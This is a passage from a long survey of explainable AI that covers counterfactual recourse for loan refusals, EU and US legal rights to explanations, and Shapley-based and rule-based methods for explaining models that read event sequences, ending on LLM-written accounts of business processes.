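An applicant whom the toy lender has refused can try to change the facts, for instance by earning more, or can contest the decision because an entry is wrong or because the lender had no right to use it. An applicant who wants to change the facts needs to know of an achievable change that would be enough to get the loan, while one who contests the decision needs to know which facts the lender used and how. Computer scientists have worked mostly on the first problem, which they call recourse. European law is mainly concerned with the second.

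### Searching for the smallest change

Software finds a counterfactual explanation by solving an optimisation problem. If x is the applicant's record, x′ a changed record, and d(x, x′) the distance between them, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 10

The applicant (aged 30, income 40,000, one missed payment) has a score of 8 and needs 2 more points. If d is the straight-line distance, with income measured in tens of thousands, the nearest record that the lender would approve has an income of about 43,100, 0.54 missed payments and an age of 30 years and six days. That record scores exactly 10, but nobody can miss 0.54 of a payment.

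A common alternative divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between applicants, then adds up the results. Explanations chosen this way tend to change fewer features. Suppose the typical variation is 20,000 for income, one for missed payments, and 15 years for age.

| Change | New score | Distance | Can the applicant bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 50,000 | 10 | 0.5 | Perhaps |
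| No missed payment | 11 | 1 | Only by waiting, unless the entry is wrong |
| Age rises to 50 | 10 | 1.33 | Only by waiting twenty years |

In a town where incomes vary by only 5,000, the same raise would have a distance of 2, and removing the missed payment would be the smallest change. The advice the applicant gets therefore depends partly on the scale the designer chooses.

### Making the result usable

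Designers can exclude features that people cannot change, such as age, but a simple list of fixed features is too crude. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment, but if the lender counts only payments missed in the last three years, and this one is two years old, the applicant will score 8 + 3 + 0.1 = 11.1 after waiting a year. For many people, waiting is better advice than finding another 10,000 of income, but a search that treats missed payments as fixed would never suggest it.

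Distance is also a poor measure of effort. One person can earn 10,000 more by working overtime, while another would have to change careers. A better search minimises the effort required of the individual applicant, though the lender usually has to guess how much that is.

The changed record should also be plausible. A search over more features might combine a salary of 50,000 with a job whose pay scale ends at 45,000. Penalising records unlike those of real applicants prevents this.

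Actions have side effects as well. If the applicant trains for two years to earn more, they will be 32 by the end, and an income of 49,000 will be enough (9.8 − 3 + 3.2 = 10). But if they borrow money for the training and miss another payment, even 50,000 will give them only 10 − 6 + 3.2 = 7.2, less than they have now. The search should therefore compare actions instead of edited records:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x after a) ≥ 10, for actions a that are open to this applicant

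Here "x after a" includes everything that the action changes. To work this out, the lender needs to know what causes what in the applicant's life, which is much harder than running its own model.

The advice also has to remain valid when the lender updates its model. Retraining can change the reasons for a refusal after the applicant has spent a year acting on the old ones. If the new model gives income a weight of 1.8 instead of 2, an applicant who has reached an income of 50,000 scores 9 and is refused again. The lender could recommend an income that qualifies under both weights, about 55,600, but the extra 5,600 would be unnecessary if the update never came. It could instead promise to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a year. This seems fairer, since the lender decides when to retrain.

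These constraints make counterfactuals more useful for recourse but can make them less useful for contesting a decision. An applicant who is told only about income won't learn that the lender counted a missed payment, which may belong to somebody else. If it does, correcting the error would raise the score to 11 immediately. They also won't learn that the lender used their age, which they may have legal grounds to challenge. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, warn of "fair-washing", where an explanation makes a model look fairer than it is. A lender could do this using only true counterfactuals, by always choosing the one about income.

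### A catalogue of 60 actions

People want explanations for more than recourse. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what information they would want from an AI system and what they would do with it. The doctors imagined using a system's recommendation to help choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. They thought aloud while looking at a mock-up of the screen, for 72 minutes on average.

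The researchers sorted 737 quotes from the interviews into 12 categories of information and 60 types of action. A second researcher independently coded 160 of the quotes, and the two agreed well (83.5% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance). The categories fall into four themes:

| Theme | Information people wanted |
|---|---|
| How the model treats a case | The variables it used; how different data would change the outcome |
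| How the model was made | Technical specification and accuracy; its creators' assumptions; sources and use of data |
| The user's surroundings | Trusted outside references; qualifications of the people involved; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
| Accountability | How to get help or give feedback; consequences for the user; consequences for others, such as patients |

Of the 60 actions, 13 take place within the system, such as requesting more information, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with one's own knowledge or recognising an alternative treatment. Mental actions came up 2,190 times, compared with 200 for actions within the system and 270 for those outside it.

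A counterfactual search shows how different data would change the outcome, which is only one of the 12 kinds of information. Information about how to get help led to the most actions outside the system. Participants wanted to know whom to contact and how long a response would take. One doctor said a medical question needed an answer within about 20 minutes, and a teacher worried that a correction might arrive a semester too late. In a refusal letter, a lender could likewise say where to send a correction and when it will reply.

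Developers test an explanation with the catalogue by writing down which information should lead to which action, then checking whether users take that action. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that helps welfare workers decide which reports of children at risk to investigate. The developers might expect a risk score to make workers change their decisions. If interviews showed that workers mostly wanted to consult colleagues, the developers could add information about how colleagues had handled similar cases, and test again. They could also use a survey that asks users to pick out the actions an explanation enabled from a list that also includes other actions.

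This is more informative than asking people whether an explanation is "actionable", but the catalogue has two weaknesses as a test. It records what people said they would do with a non-interactive screen, and Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative. It also counts changes of belief as actions. One doctor said that seeing the variables would make them trust the application more. If that counts as actionability, a false but reassuring explanation can pass the test. Developers should check separately whether the trust is warranted.

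The participants were also professionals who would use a system to make decisions about others. A refused borrower or a wrongly placed student may want different things from an explanation. One teacher came close to their point of view when told that a system was 95% accurate, asking whether the people in the other 5% would know how to correct the mistake.

### The European right to an explanation

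In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer in Austria, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but CK had trouble enforcing the ruling.

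A Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

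The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and easy to obtain, so a company cannot satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. It also cannot withhold an explanation on the grounds that its system is too complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, because the main purpose of the right is to let them express their view and contest the decision.

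The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement. The Court added that the company would have to explain any difference between CK's real profile and the result it had sent her.

For credit profiles, the Court said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to endorsing counterfactuals, but a single counterfactual may not be enough. An applicant told "You would have been approved with an income of 50,000" would not learn that the lender also used age and missed payments. The toy lender would be safer giving all three counterfactuals, which together identify every fact it used. Even that would fail if an applicant had two sufficient grounds for refusal and each counterfactual removed only one.

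### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that humans help make, if they are based on the output of certain high-risk systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" (quoted in Bringas Colmenarejo et al.) of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

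Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delays other parts of the Act but does not amend Article 86. For the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, it postpones the classification rules and the main duties of makers and users until 2 December 2027.

The right may have little effect for now. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. As worded, this exemption appears to cover the duty to explain, so a lender that kept its old scoring model might never owe an explanation under Article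 86. The GDPR would still apply if the lender made its decisions automatically.

Supervision is also incomplete. In the summer of 2026, several member states had still not appointed the authorities meant to supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### American reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, an American lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them how to request these. The lender doesn't have to explain how its model works. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough, so the toy lender could not just write "You scored 8 and needed 10."

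According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant would find it puzzling. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "income" and "missed payment" could be enough, without mentioning 50,000. An applicant can learn from these reasons which entries to check, but not how much those entries would have to change.

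The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders cannot excuse vague reasons by saying their algorithms are complex. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot pick the closest item from a sample list of reasons if it doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The underlying duties come from the Act and Regulation B, so they don't depend on the circulars.

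| | GDPR | Article 86 | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Concise and in plain language | Clear and meaningful | Reasons in words, not just a score |
| Completeness | The data used and the principles applied, but not the whole algorithm | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
| Specificity | This person's data and result | This decision | The actual reasons for this refusal |
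| Fit to the person | They must be able to understand and contest the decision | Not spelled out | Little beyond the choice of reasons |
| Who checks | Data protection authorities and courts | National market surveillance authorities | Federal regulators, and courts if the applicant sues |

None of the three requires the lender to find a change the applicant can realistically make, so even "You would have been approved at 50" could be part of a lawful explanation.

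### From legal duties to technical properties

Two groups of researchers have tried to translate such duties into properties that developers can work with. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, start from the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues and add five that concern the process around an explanation. One is whether people can object to the decision or its explanation, and another is whether they can save the explanation for later. Fresz and colleagues then work out which properties three areas of European and German law require:

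| | Company directors who rely on a model | People subject to a decision | Product safety and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check whether the output is plausible | Understand the decision and object to it | Find defects in the model |
| Fidelity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness, balanced against brevity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contrast with other outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fit to the recipient | Yes | Yes | No |
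| A way to object | No | Yes | No |
| A format people can save | Yes | No | Yes |

German courts require company directors to check the plausibility of an outside expert's advice before relying on it, and Fresz and colleagues argue that directors should check a model's output the same way. An explanation's completeness matters less for product safety, since an explanation that reveals only whether a model uses a protected attribute can still expose a defect.

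Two of their judgements are doubtful. Where fidelity can't be guaranteed, they accept agreement between several explanation methods instead, but the interventions on a language model showed that methods can agree and still be wrong. They also don't require that refused applicants get explanations in a format they can save. Someone who contests a refusal months later needs a record of the original reasons, especially if the lender has since retrained its model.

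Fresz and colleagues also thought that counterfactuals alone might not satisfy a right to explanation, because a counterfactual reveals so little about how the model reached its decision. They recommended adding feature attributions. The Court of Justice later viewed counterfactuals for credit profiles more favourably, but the problem with the single counterfactual about income supports the researchers' caution.

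Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues map five technical properties onto five legal ones. Truthfulness, a legal property, depends on several technical properties, including fidelity, stability, and equal fidelity across groups of people. Intelligibility corresponds to low complexity. Accessibility, which means that people can easily find and obtain the explanation, has no direct technical counterpart. The other two legal properties concern what the applicable law requires and what the explanation is for. The paper recommends that developers start with these two, because they determine which explanation method to use, then balance the remaining properties and check the result against the law again.

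The paper also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. "You lost 3 points for the missed payment" explains a loan refusal, but it doesn't show that the lender was allowed to count that payment or obtained the record lawfully. Someone who contests a decision often needs both an explanation and a justification, and no explanation method can extract a legal justification from the model.

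### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could refuse to tell CK anything more in order to protect its trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

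This arrangement also helps with fidelity. CK could see that the explanation she was given conflicted with the refusal, but she couldn't find out what the system had done. An authority with access to the formula and other people's scores can check. However, the process is slow. CK's dispute was over a contract for €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice.

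Researchers proposed counterfactuals for automated decisions to give people useful advice while keeping the model secret, as Fresz and colleagues recount, but each counterfactual reveals something about the model. If the toy lender tells an applicant that either 10,000 more in income or 20 more years of age would have been just enough, anyone who knows that the formula is linear can conclude that the two are worth the same number of points. With a few more refusal letters, they could work out the rest. Each answer reveals less about a complex model, but a competitor could submit thousands of applications. Fresz and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests to protect the privacy of people in the training data, and this would also slow down copying of the model. A limit of a few explanations per real application would hardly affect honest applicants.

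### Gaming

A lender may also worry that applicants will use explanations to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If a counterfactual explanation shows that a higher income would have led to approval, an applicant could get a better-paid job, which would improve their finances, or arrange for a relative to pay them 10,000 for a single month, which would improve only their record.

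Secrecy is a poor solution here because it also stops the first applicant. It is better to check the facts, for instance by asking for a year of payslips, or to stop using features that are easy to fake. But the second option makes recourse harder. Age is almost impossible to fake because nobody can change it, so a lender that cared only about preventing manipulation would base its decisions on things its applicants cannot change.

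The case for secrecy is much stronger for fraud detection, as the example of the credit card fraudsters showed. The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. According to Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, EU rules require online marketplaces and search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings and how much each matters, but they need not publish details that would let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A lender could likewise tell applicants that income counts and how much would be enough, without revealing how it detects fake payslips.

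## Temporal order when a model reads a sequence

Suppose a bank's fraud model reads an account's history event by event and flags the account only if a password reset comes before a large transfer, because thieves who take over accounts behave that way. The model does not flag a customer who makes a large transfer and then resets the password. "The reset and the transfer mattered" is a true explanation of a flagged account, but an analyst who relies on it will wrongly expect the model to flag this customer too.

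### Why ordinary attributions lose the order

Shapley values have the same gap because the method replaces events but never reorders them. Let the model's output be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and let the reference for each event be an ordinary login. A flag requires both events, so each gets 0.5. Each would also get 0.5 under a cruder model that flags any account with both events, in either order. For the customer who made the transfer first, no combination of the real events and ordinary logins leads to a flag, so both events get 0, as if they had nothing to do with the outcome.

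In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) compared three networks trained on sequences of eight symbols. The first had to answer yes if the sequence begins with two identical symbols, the second if any two neighbours are identical, and the third if any symbol occurs twice. All three answer yes to 11234567. For such sequences, ordinary Shapley values gave equal credit to the first two symbols and none to the rest in all three networks, so they could not distinguish the three rules.

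Their remedy doubles the number of features. Each symbol gets one feature for being present and another for being in its place, and shuffling the symbol's position hides the second. In a simplified version with a single feature for the order, the fraud model would flag the account half the time when the order is hidden. The reset and the transfer get 5/12 each, and the order gets 1/6. For the cruder model the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the two models now get different explanations.

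Lu and Datta also distinguish a symbol's absolute position from its position relative to other symbols. They found that the language model BERT relied on the absolute position of a sentence's subject to choose the matching verb form. Adding a # at the start of a sentence moved the subject and caused an error. A fraud model that had learned to detect a reset only as the third event would fail in the same way if an extra login came before the reset.

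The explanation for the customer with two zeros must also show that the order of events prevented a flag. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) moves each event through every position in the sequence and computes its Shapley value at each one. With only the reset and the transfer, the transfer's value is 0 in first position and 0.5 in second. Its average, 0.25, measures the importance of the event itself, and its slope, +0.5 per position, means that a later transfer favours a flag. The reset has the same average and a slope of −0.5. Both accounts get the same numbers, so the analyst also has to know which event came first in each.

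In a hospital example, Hill and colleagues shuffled the order of a patient's tests and medications. The model had predicted a stay of less than three days from the original order, but it often predicted a longer stay after shuffling. Some shuffled histories may be medically impossible, for instance if a drug comes before the illness it treats, so part of the change may reflect erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as with greyed-out photographs.

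### Rules with positions and distances

An analyst would probably find a rule easier to use than a table of slopes. *REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) starts from Anchors, a method that explains an output with a rule, which is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output. For a model that judges whether a sentence is positive, Anchors gave the same explanation, the words "never" and "fails", for two sentences with opposite results. One said that someone never fails an exam, and the other said that he never attends lectures, so he fails.

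REX adds two kinds of condition to the vocabulary of an existing explanation method:

- A position condition concerns one event: event j is a reset, and j ≤ 5.
- An order condition concerns two events: event j is a reset, event k is a large transfer, and k − j ≥ 1.

The order condition is the same as the fraud model's rule. For the sentence about exams, REX required "fails" to come immediately after "never" (k − j = 1), and for the one about lectures it required a distance of at least 2. LIME can use the same conditions as features, so that it scores "not" coming before "bad" as well as each word.

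To find which conditions matter, REX deletes some events, may then swap two neighbouring ones, and runs the model on the result. Swapping only neighbours keeps the search manageable, but if ten logins separate the reset from the transfer, REX can test the effect of reversing the reset and the transfer only when it happens to delete all ten logins first.

Liu and Zhang tested REX on two sentiment models (a recurrent network and a transformer) and on a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. For each input, they generated 10,000 similar inputs and measured how many of these the explanation covered and how often its prediction was right.

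| | Sentiment, recurrent | Anomalies | Sentiment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: Anchors | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Coverage: Anchors with REX | 12.3% | 8.7% | 14.2% |
| Precision: Anchors | 93.5% | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| Precision: Anchors with REX | 95.8% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Coverage: LIME | 10.0% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Coverage: LIME with REX | 46.3% | 30.7% | 51.1% |

Coverage at least doubled in nearly every case, and precision fell only for Anchors on the anomalies. But the comparison favours REX, because REX's own procedure generated the similar inputs. These varied in length, and an ordinary Anchors rule strictly applies only to inputs as long as the original. The anomaly test also had just nine inputs.

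REX counts positions, so it can treat a reset one minute before a transfer the same as a reset one year before it. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) builds real delays into the model itself, predicting the next event with rules that pair each earlier event with a minimum and maximum delay. A rule might require a reset between 2 and 48 hours ago and a large transfer within the last hour. These delays also fix the order, since any reset that fits the rule must have come before the transfer. People can read such rules directly, so no separate explanation has to approximate the model.

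### Finding the period that matters

Developers often want to know which part of the history a model uses in general. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, answer this with a method called TIME, which measures how much a model's errors increase when parts of its input change. It works on features recorded at regular intervals, such as a patient's hourly heart rate, in three steps:

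1. Swap a feature's whole series between patients. If the errors increase, the feature matters.
2. Swap only the early or the late part, and search for the longest stretches at each end that barely matter. What remains in the middle is the important window.
3. Shuffle the values inside the window within each patient. If the errors increase, their order matters.

Each step includes a statistical test to guard against chance results. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with errors no higher than the original's, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles. If all 200 shuffles increase the errors, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

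On artificial data with known answers, TIME found 93% of the relevant features, and on average 3.7% of the features it reported were irrelevant. LIME found 71%, and 29% of the features it reported were irrelevant. Detecting whether order mattered inside a window was harder and needed more data.

Sood and Craven then examined a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital, based on their first 48 hours there. TIME selected 31 of 76 features, and the important windows were almost always recent. For some features the order of values mattered, which suggests that the network had learned trends. A new network trained on only these features and windows scored 0.836 (the chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived). The original scored 0.838, and networks trained on random selections averaged 0.801. This confirms that the selected data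 are informative, but it doesn't test the findings about order, since the new network received the values in their original order.

TIME would also give only a partial account of the fraud model. Shuffling the timing of the reset would increase the model's errors, so TIME could show that the timing matters, but not that the reset has to come before the transfer. TIME also assumes that each feature has a single important window and that all histories are the same length, which isn't true of most bank accounts.

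### Giving credit in chronological order

Asymmetric Shapley values use time for another purpose, which is to divide credit between events that carry the same information. Ordinary Shapley values count every order of revealing the features equally. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user choose the weights:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i)]

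The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. For a sequence, Frye and colleagues give all the weight to the chronological order. An event's credit is then the change in the expected output when that event becomes known, given everything before it. The credits still add up to the whole difference in output, but the method gives up symmetry, the requirement that two equally informative features get equal credit.

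Suppose the first feature is a fair coin flip that landed 1, the second is a later copy of it, and the model outputs their common value. The expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 once either is known, so whichever feature is revealed first gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. The ordinary average over both orders therefore gives each feature 0.25. Using only the chronological order gives the flip 0.5 and the copy 0.

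Frye and colleagues computed ordinary and chronological Shapley values for a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps. The ordinary values were spread over the whole second. The chronological values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the rest of the recording added little. To check this, the researchers trained a separate network on each opening stretch of the recording, and their accuracy closely matched the running total of the chronological values.

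For the fraud model, suppose that the bank flags 1% of all accounts and 20% of those with a reset. In a flagged account, the reset then gets a credit of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 and the transfer gets 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. An analyst can see from these numbers how the grounds for the flag built up, but not that the reverse order wouldn't lead to a flag, so chronological credit doesn't replace an order condition.

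### Credit for something the model never read

If the model in the coin example reads only the copy, the chronological method still gives the flip 0.5 and the copy 0. These scores are the wrong way round as an account of what the model uses, because changing the copy in the input would change the output and changing the flip would not.

The cause is the way the method fills in hidden features. It uses values that fit the revealed ones, so knowing the flip determines the copy. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead ask what would happen if someone set the feature to its value. Setting the flip to 1 also changes the later copy, but setting the copy to 1 leaves the flip alone. They then divide each credit into a direct effect, through the model's own use of the feature, and an indirect effect through other features. The credits for the flip and the copy are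 as follows:

| Method | Model reads only the flip | Model reads only the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley, hidden values fit the revealed ones | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Chronological order, hidden values fit the revealed ones | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Ordinary Shapley, hidden values ignore the revealed ones | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 (indirect) and 0.25 (direct) |

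The top two methods cannot distinguish the models. Credit for the flip can still help someone who wants to know where the outcome came from, and labelling it as indirect removes the conflict with fidelity.

Heskes and colleagues show the practical difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The model predicted roughly 6,100 to 6,200 rentals for each of two days, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13 degrees. The third method in the table attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature and did not reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Chronological values attributed the predictions mostly to the season, and causal Shapley values divided the attribution between season and temperature.

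They also object that chronological values can change when someone adds a causal link of zero strength. Take two independent fair coins and a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of them shows 1. When the output is 1, each coin gets an ordinary value of 0.25. If the user declares that the first coin precedes the second, the values change to 0 and 0.5, even though neither coin influences the other. The new values make sense as a description of when the output became predictable, since knowing the first coin alone doesn't help predict it. But it would be a mistake to read the 0 as meaning that the model could do without the first coin.

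### Causal context, and the cost of computing it

The condition a model predicts also has a place in the temporal order, because it may have caused some of the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, 40 if the patient has diabetes, and some noise. After 100 grams, a reading of 130 is close to the 125 expected without diabetes, but after 20 grams it is close to the 133 expected with diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a reader could conclude that it protects against the disease.

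Their solution treats the other features as if someone had set their values. A glucose level that someone has set gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of 0. Breakfast would also get 0 if it were revealed before glucose. However, Martin and Haufe found that an adapted version of the chronological method behaves inconsistently when one feature affects another through a third.

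A value of 0 for breakfast correctly reflects that it is unrelated to diabetes, but a good model still uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading. The method describes how features relate to the condition, so it suits a scientist better than someone checking a deployed model. It also requires a known causal graph, and Martin and Haufe developed it only for static data.

Respecting a known order can save computing time. If every event has a fixed place in time, there is only one order in which to reveal them, and a history of 178 steps requires 179 expected outputs. Many datasets have only a partial order, with some features known to precede others. For these, *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) groups all orders that place the same features before the one under study, because those orders give that feature the same credit. One medical network had 741 billion permissible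 orders but only about 2,000 groups per feature on average, and finding all the groups took less than a second.

The exact method works only for tree-shaped causal graphs. For other graphs, Companeetz and colleagues randomly sample permissible orders. In their test, 1,000 orders gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the larger errors mostly on very small values. Neither approach makes the expected outputs easier to compute, and that may be the harder part for a large neural network.

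### Predictions about business cases

Companies also use models to predict how an ongoing case will end, such as whether a customer will accept a loan offer. Each case is a sequence of events, and changing an early event can change what happens next. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) explain such predictions with a version of Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation. They do not try to explain how the case unfolded.

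The theory can handle cases where one cause takes effect before another can. In one example, a blood transfusion triggers a fatal allergic reaction in a patient who would otherwise have died from high potassium. Without the reaction, the patient would still have died, so a simple what-if test finds no cause.

Their tool, AC4PM, approximates causes in four steps:

1. It takes the histories in the training data and adds 100 from a simulator, a network trained to predict the next event.
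2. Among histories with a different prediction, it looks for the shortest opening stretch after which every known history gets that different prediction.
3. The events that differ from the original within this stretch form a candidate cause. The tool discards the candidate if a smaller part of it also goes with a changed prediction.
4. Each event in a remaining set gets a responsibility of 1/(1 + the size of the set). An event in several sets keeps its highest score.

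AC4PM uses time to find causes, and it considers only histories that the process could plausibly produce. But it outputs a ranking of events, which doesn't show whether the order in which they happened mattered. In a three-event history of login, reset and transfer, the reset and the transfer would each get 1/2 for both the fraud model and the cruder model that ignores order.

Yaacov and colleagues compared it with LIME and SHAP on 22 datasets, using a neural network and boosted trees. They ran each method ten times per case. Stability is the similarity of the explanations across runs, with a maximum of 1. Size is the share of the history needed for a sufficient explanation, where sufficient means that every case in the data with the same named events gets the same prediction. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets, so a fair comparison with it has to use the other ten. Averaged over datasets,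 the results are:

| | Stability, neural network | Stability, boosted trees | Size, neural network | Size, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4PM, 22 datasets | 0.88 | 0.88 | 16% | 14% |
| LIME, 22 datasets | 0.67 | 0.87 | 50% | 32% |
| AC4PM, ten datasets | 0.83 | 0.83 | 18% | 16% |
| SHAP, ten datasets | 0.72 | 0.93 | 20% | 14% |

AC4PM's explanations were much shorter than LIME's. Yaacov and colleagues say AC4PM's explanations were also consistently smaller than SHAP's, but the averages are close, and SHAP did better on both measures for boosted trees. AC4PM finished on every dataset, but it took up to 11 minutes per explanation, while LIME took at most 41 seconds.

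The size measure has a weakness too. In a varied process, few cases share even two or three events in the same places, so a small set of events can count as sufficient because few other cases could contradict it. This may partly explain why AC4PM's explanations got shorter as the processes became more complex, which Yaacov and colleagues read as a sign of focus. They have not yet compared the explanations with known correct answers, and their version ignores the time between events.

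### Whether people use the order they are shown

An explanation's stability and size don't show whether it gets the order right. Researchers can test this with artificial tasks, where they know which order the model needs. Lu and Datta's three networks and the simulations for TIME are tests of this kind. Researchers can also use the explanation to predict a failure and then try to cause it, as Lu and Datta did by adding a # to a sentence.

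The most direct evidence about people comes from Liu and Zhang, who asked 19 computer science students to predict a sentiment model's output. The students saw five sentences with explanations, then judged ten altered versions of each, and could answer "I don't know". With ordinary Anchors rules, they made predictions for 43.9% of the new sentences, and 48.3% of those predictions were right, which is close to chance. With REX, they made predictions for 68.8% and were right 87.3% of the time. For one of the five sentences, only 18.1% of predictions based on the ordinary rule were right, so either the rule's lack of order information misled people or the rule failed in some other way.

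The study doesn't settle that question because REX changes more than the order. Its rules also apply to sentences of any length, and Liu and Zhang found that students often applied the ordinary rules to sentences of the wrong length. The same students used both kinds of rule, and the altered sentences again came from REX's own procedure. Heskes and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to credit the root cause in a chain of events, but they didn't test their own explanations on people.

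A simple experiment could isolate the effect of stating order in an explanation. One group of analysts would read "the reset and the transfer mattered", and another would read "the reset came before the transfer, and that order mattered". Both groups would then predict the model's decision for a customer who made the transfer first.

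## Temporal order when explaining processes and agents

The fraud model makes one decision about a finished history, but many outcomes result from a series of steps. A parking fine may take weeks because of what several clerks and programs did one after another, and a robot may end up in a kitchen because of a choice it made earlier. Explaining such an outcome requires explaining the steps that led to it.

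### Situation-aware explanations of business processes

Companies record their processes in event logs, which list the activities in each case and their times. A common way to explain an outcome is to turn each case into a row of a table, train a model to predict the outcome, and run LIME or SHAP on that model. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) raises four objections to such explanations: they ignore the rules about which activity may follow which, leave out circumstances missing from the log, don't reflect which activities depend on which, and are hard for staff to understand. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) repeats all four.

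The alternative that Fahland and colleagues propose, situation-aware explainability, has four steps:

1. Process discovery finds which activities directly follow one another, and how often.
2. Causal discovery uses the times in the log to estimate which activities' timing depends on which others.
3. The software adds context to the log, such as the region of the city, and an attribution method scores the features of each activity.
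4. GPT-4 receives these results as text, together with the user's question, and writes a short account.

In one simulated example, an officer who finds a car parked in a hazardous place submits an extended fine and then calls a tow truck. A user asks why these fines take so long. The truck always comes after the fine, so someone who saw only the order of activities might conclude that a slow form delays the truck. The causal results contain no link between the fine and the truck. If that is right, a shorter form would speed up the fine but not the truck.

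The causal step can go wrong because it uses LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes. For example, a busy Saturday that slowed two unrelated activities could make one appear to delay the other.

### What the added knowledge did for readers

Fahland and colleagues tested the written accounts on students, IBM researchers and Reddit users, and analysed 47 responses. Each participant read about late pizzas, slow parking fines and slow loan offers. For each case, they saw a reference explanation by the researchers and one by GPT-4. The researchers had given GPT-4 more information for one group of participants than for the other.

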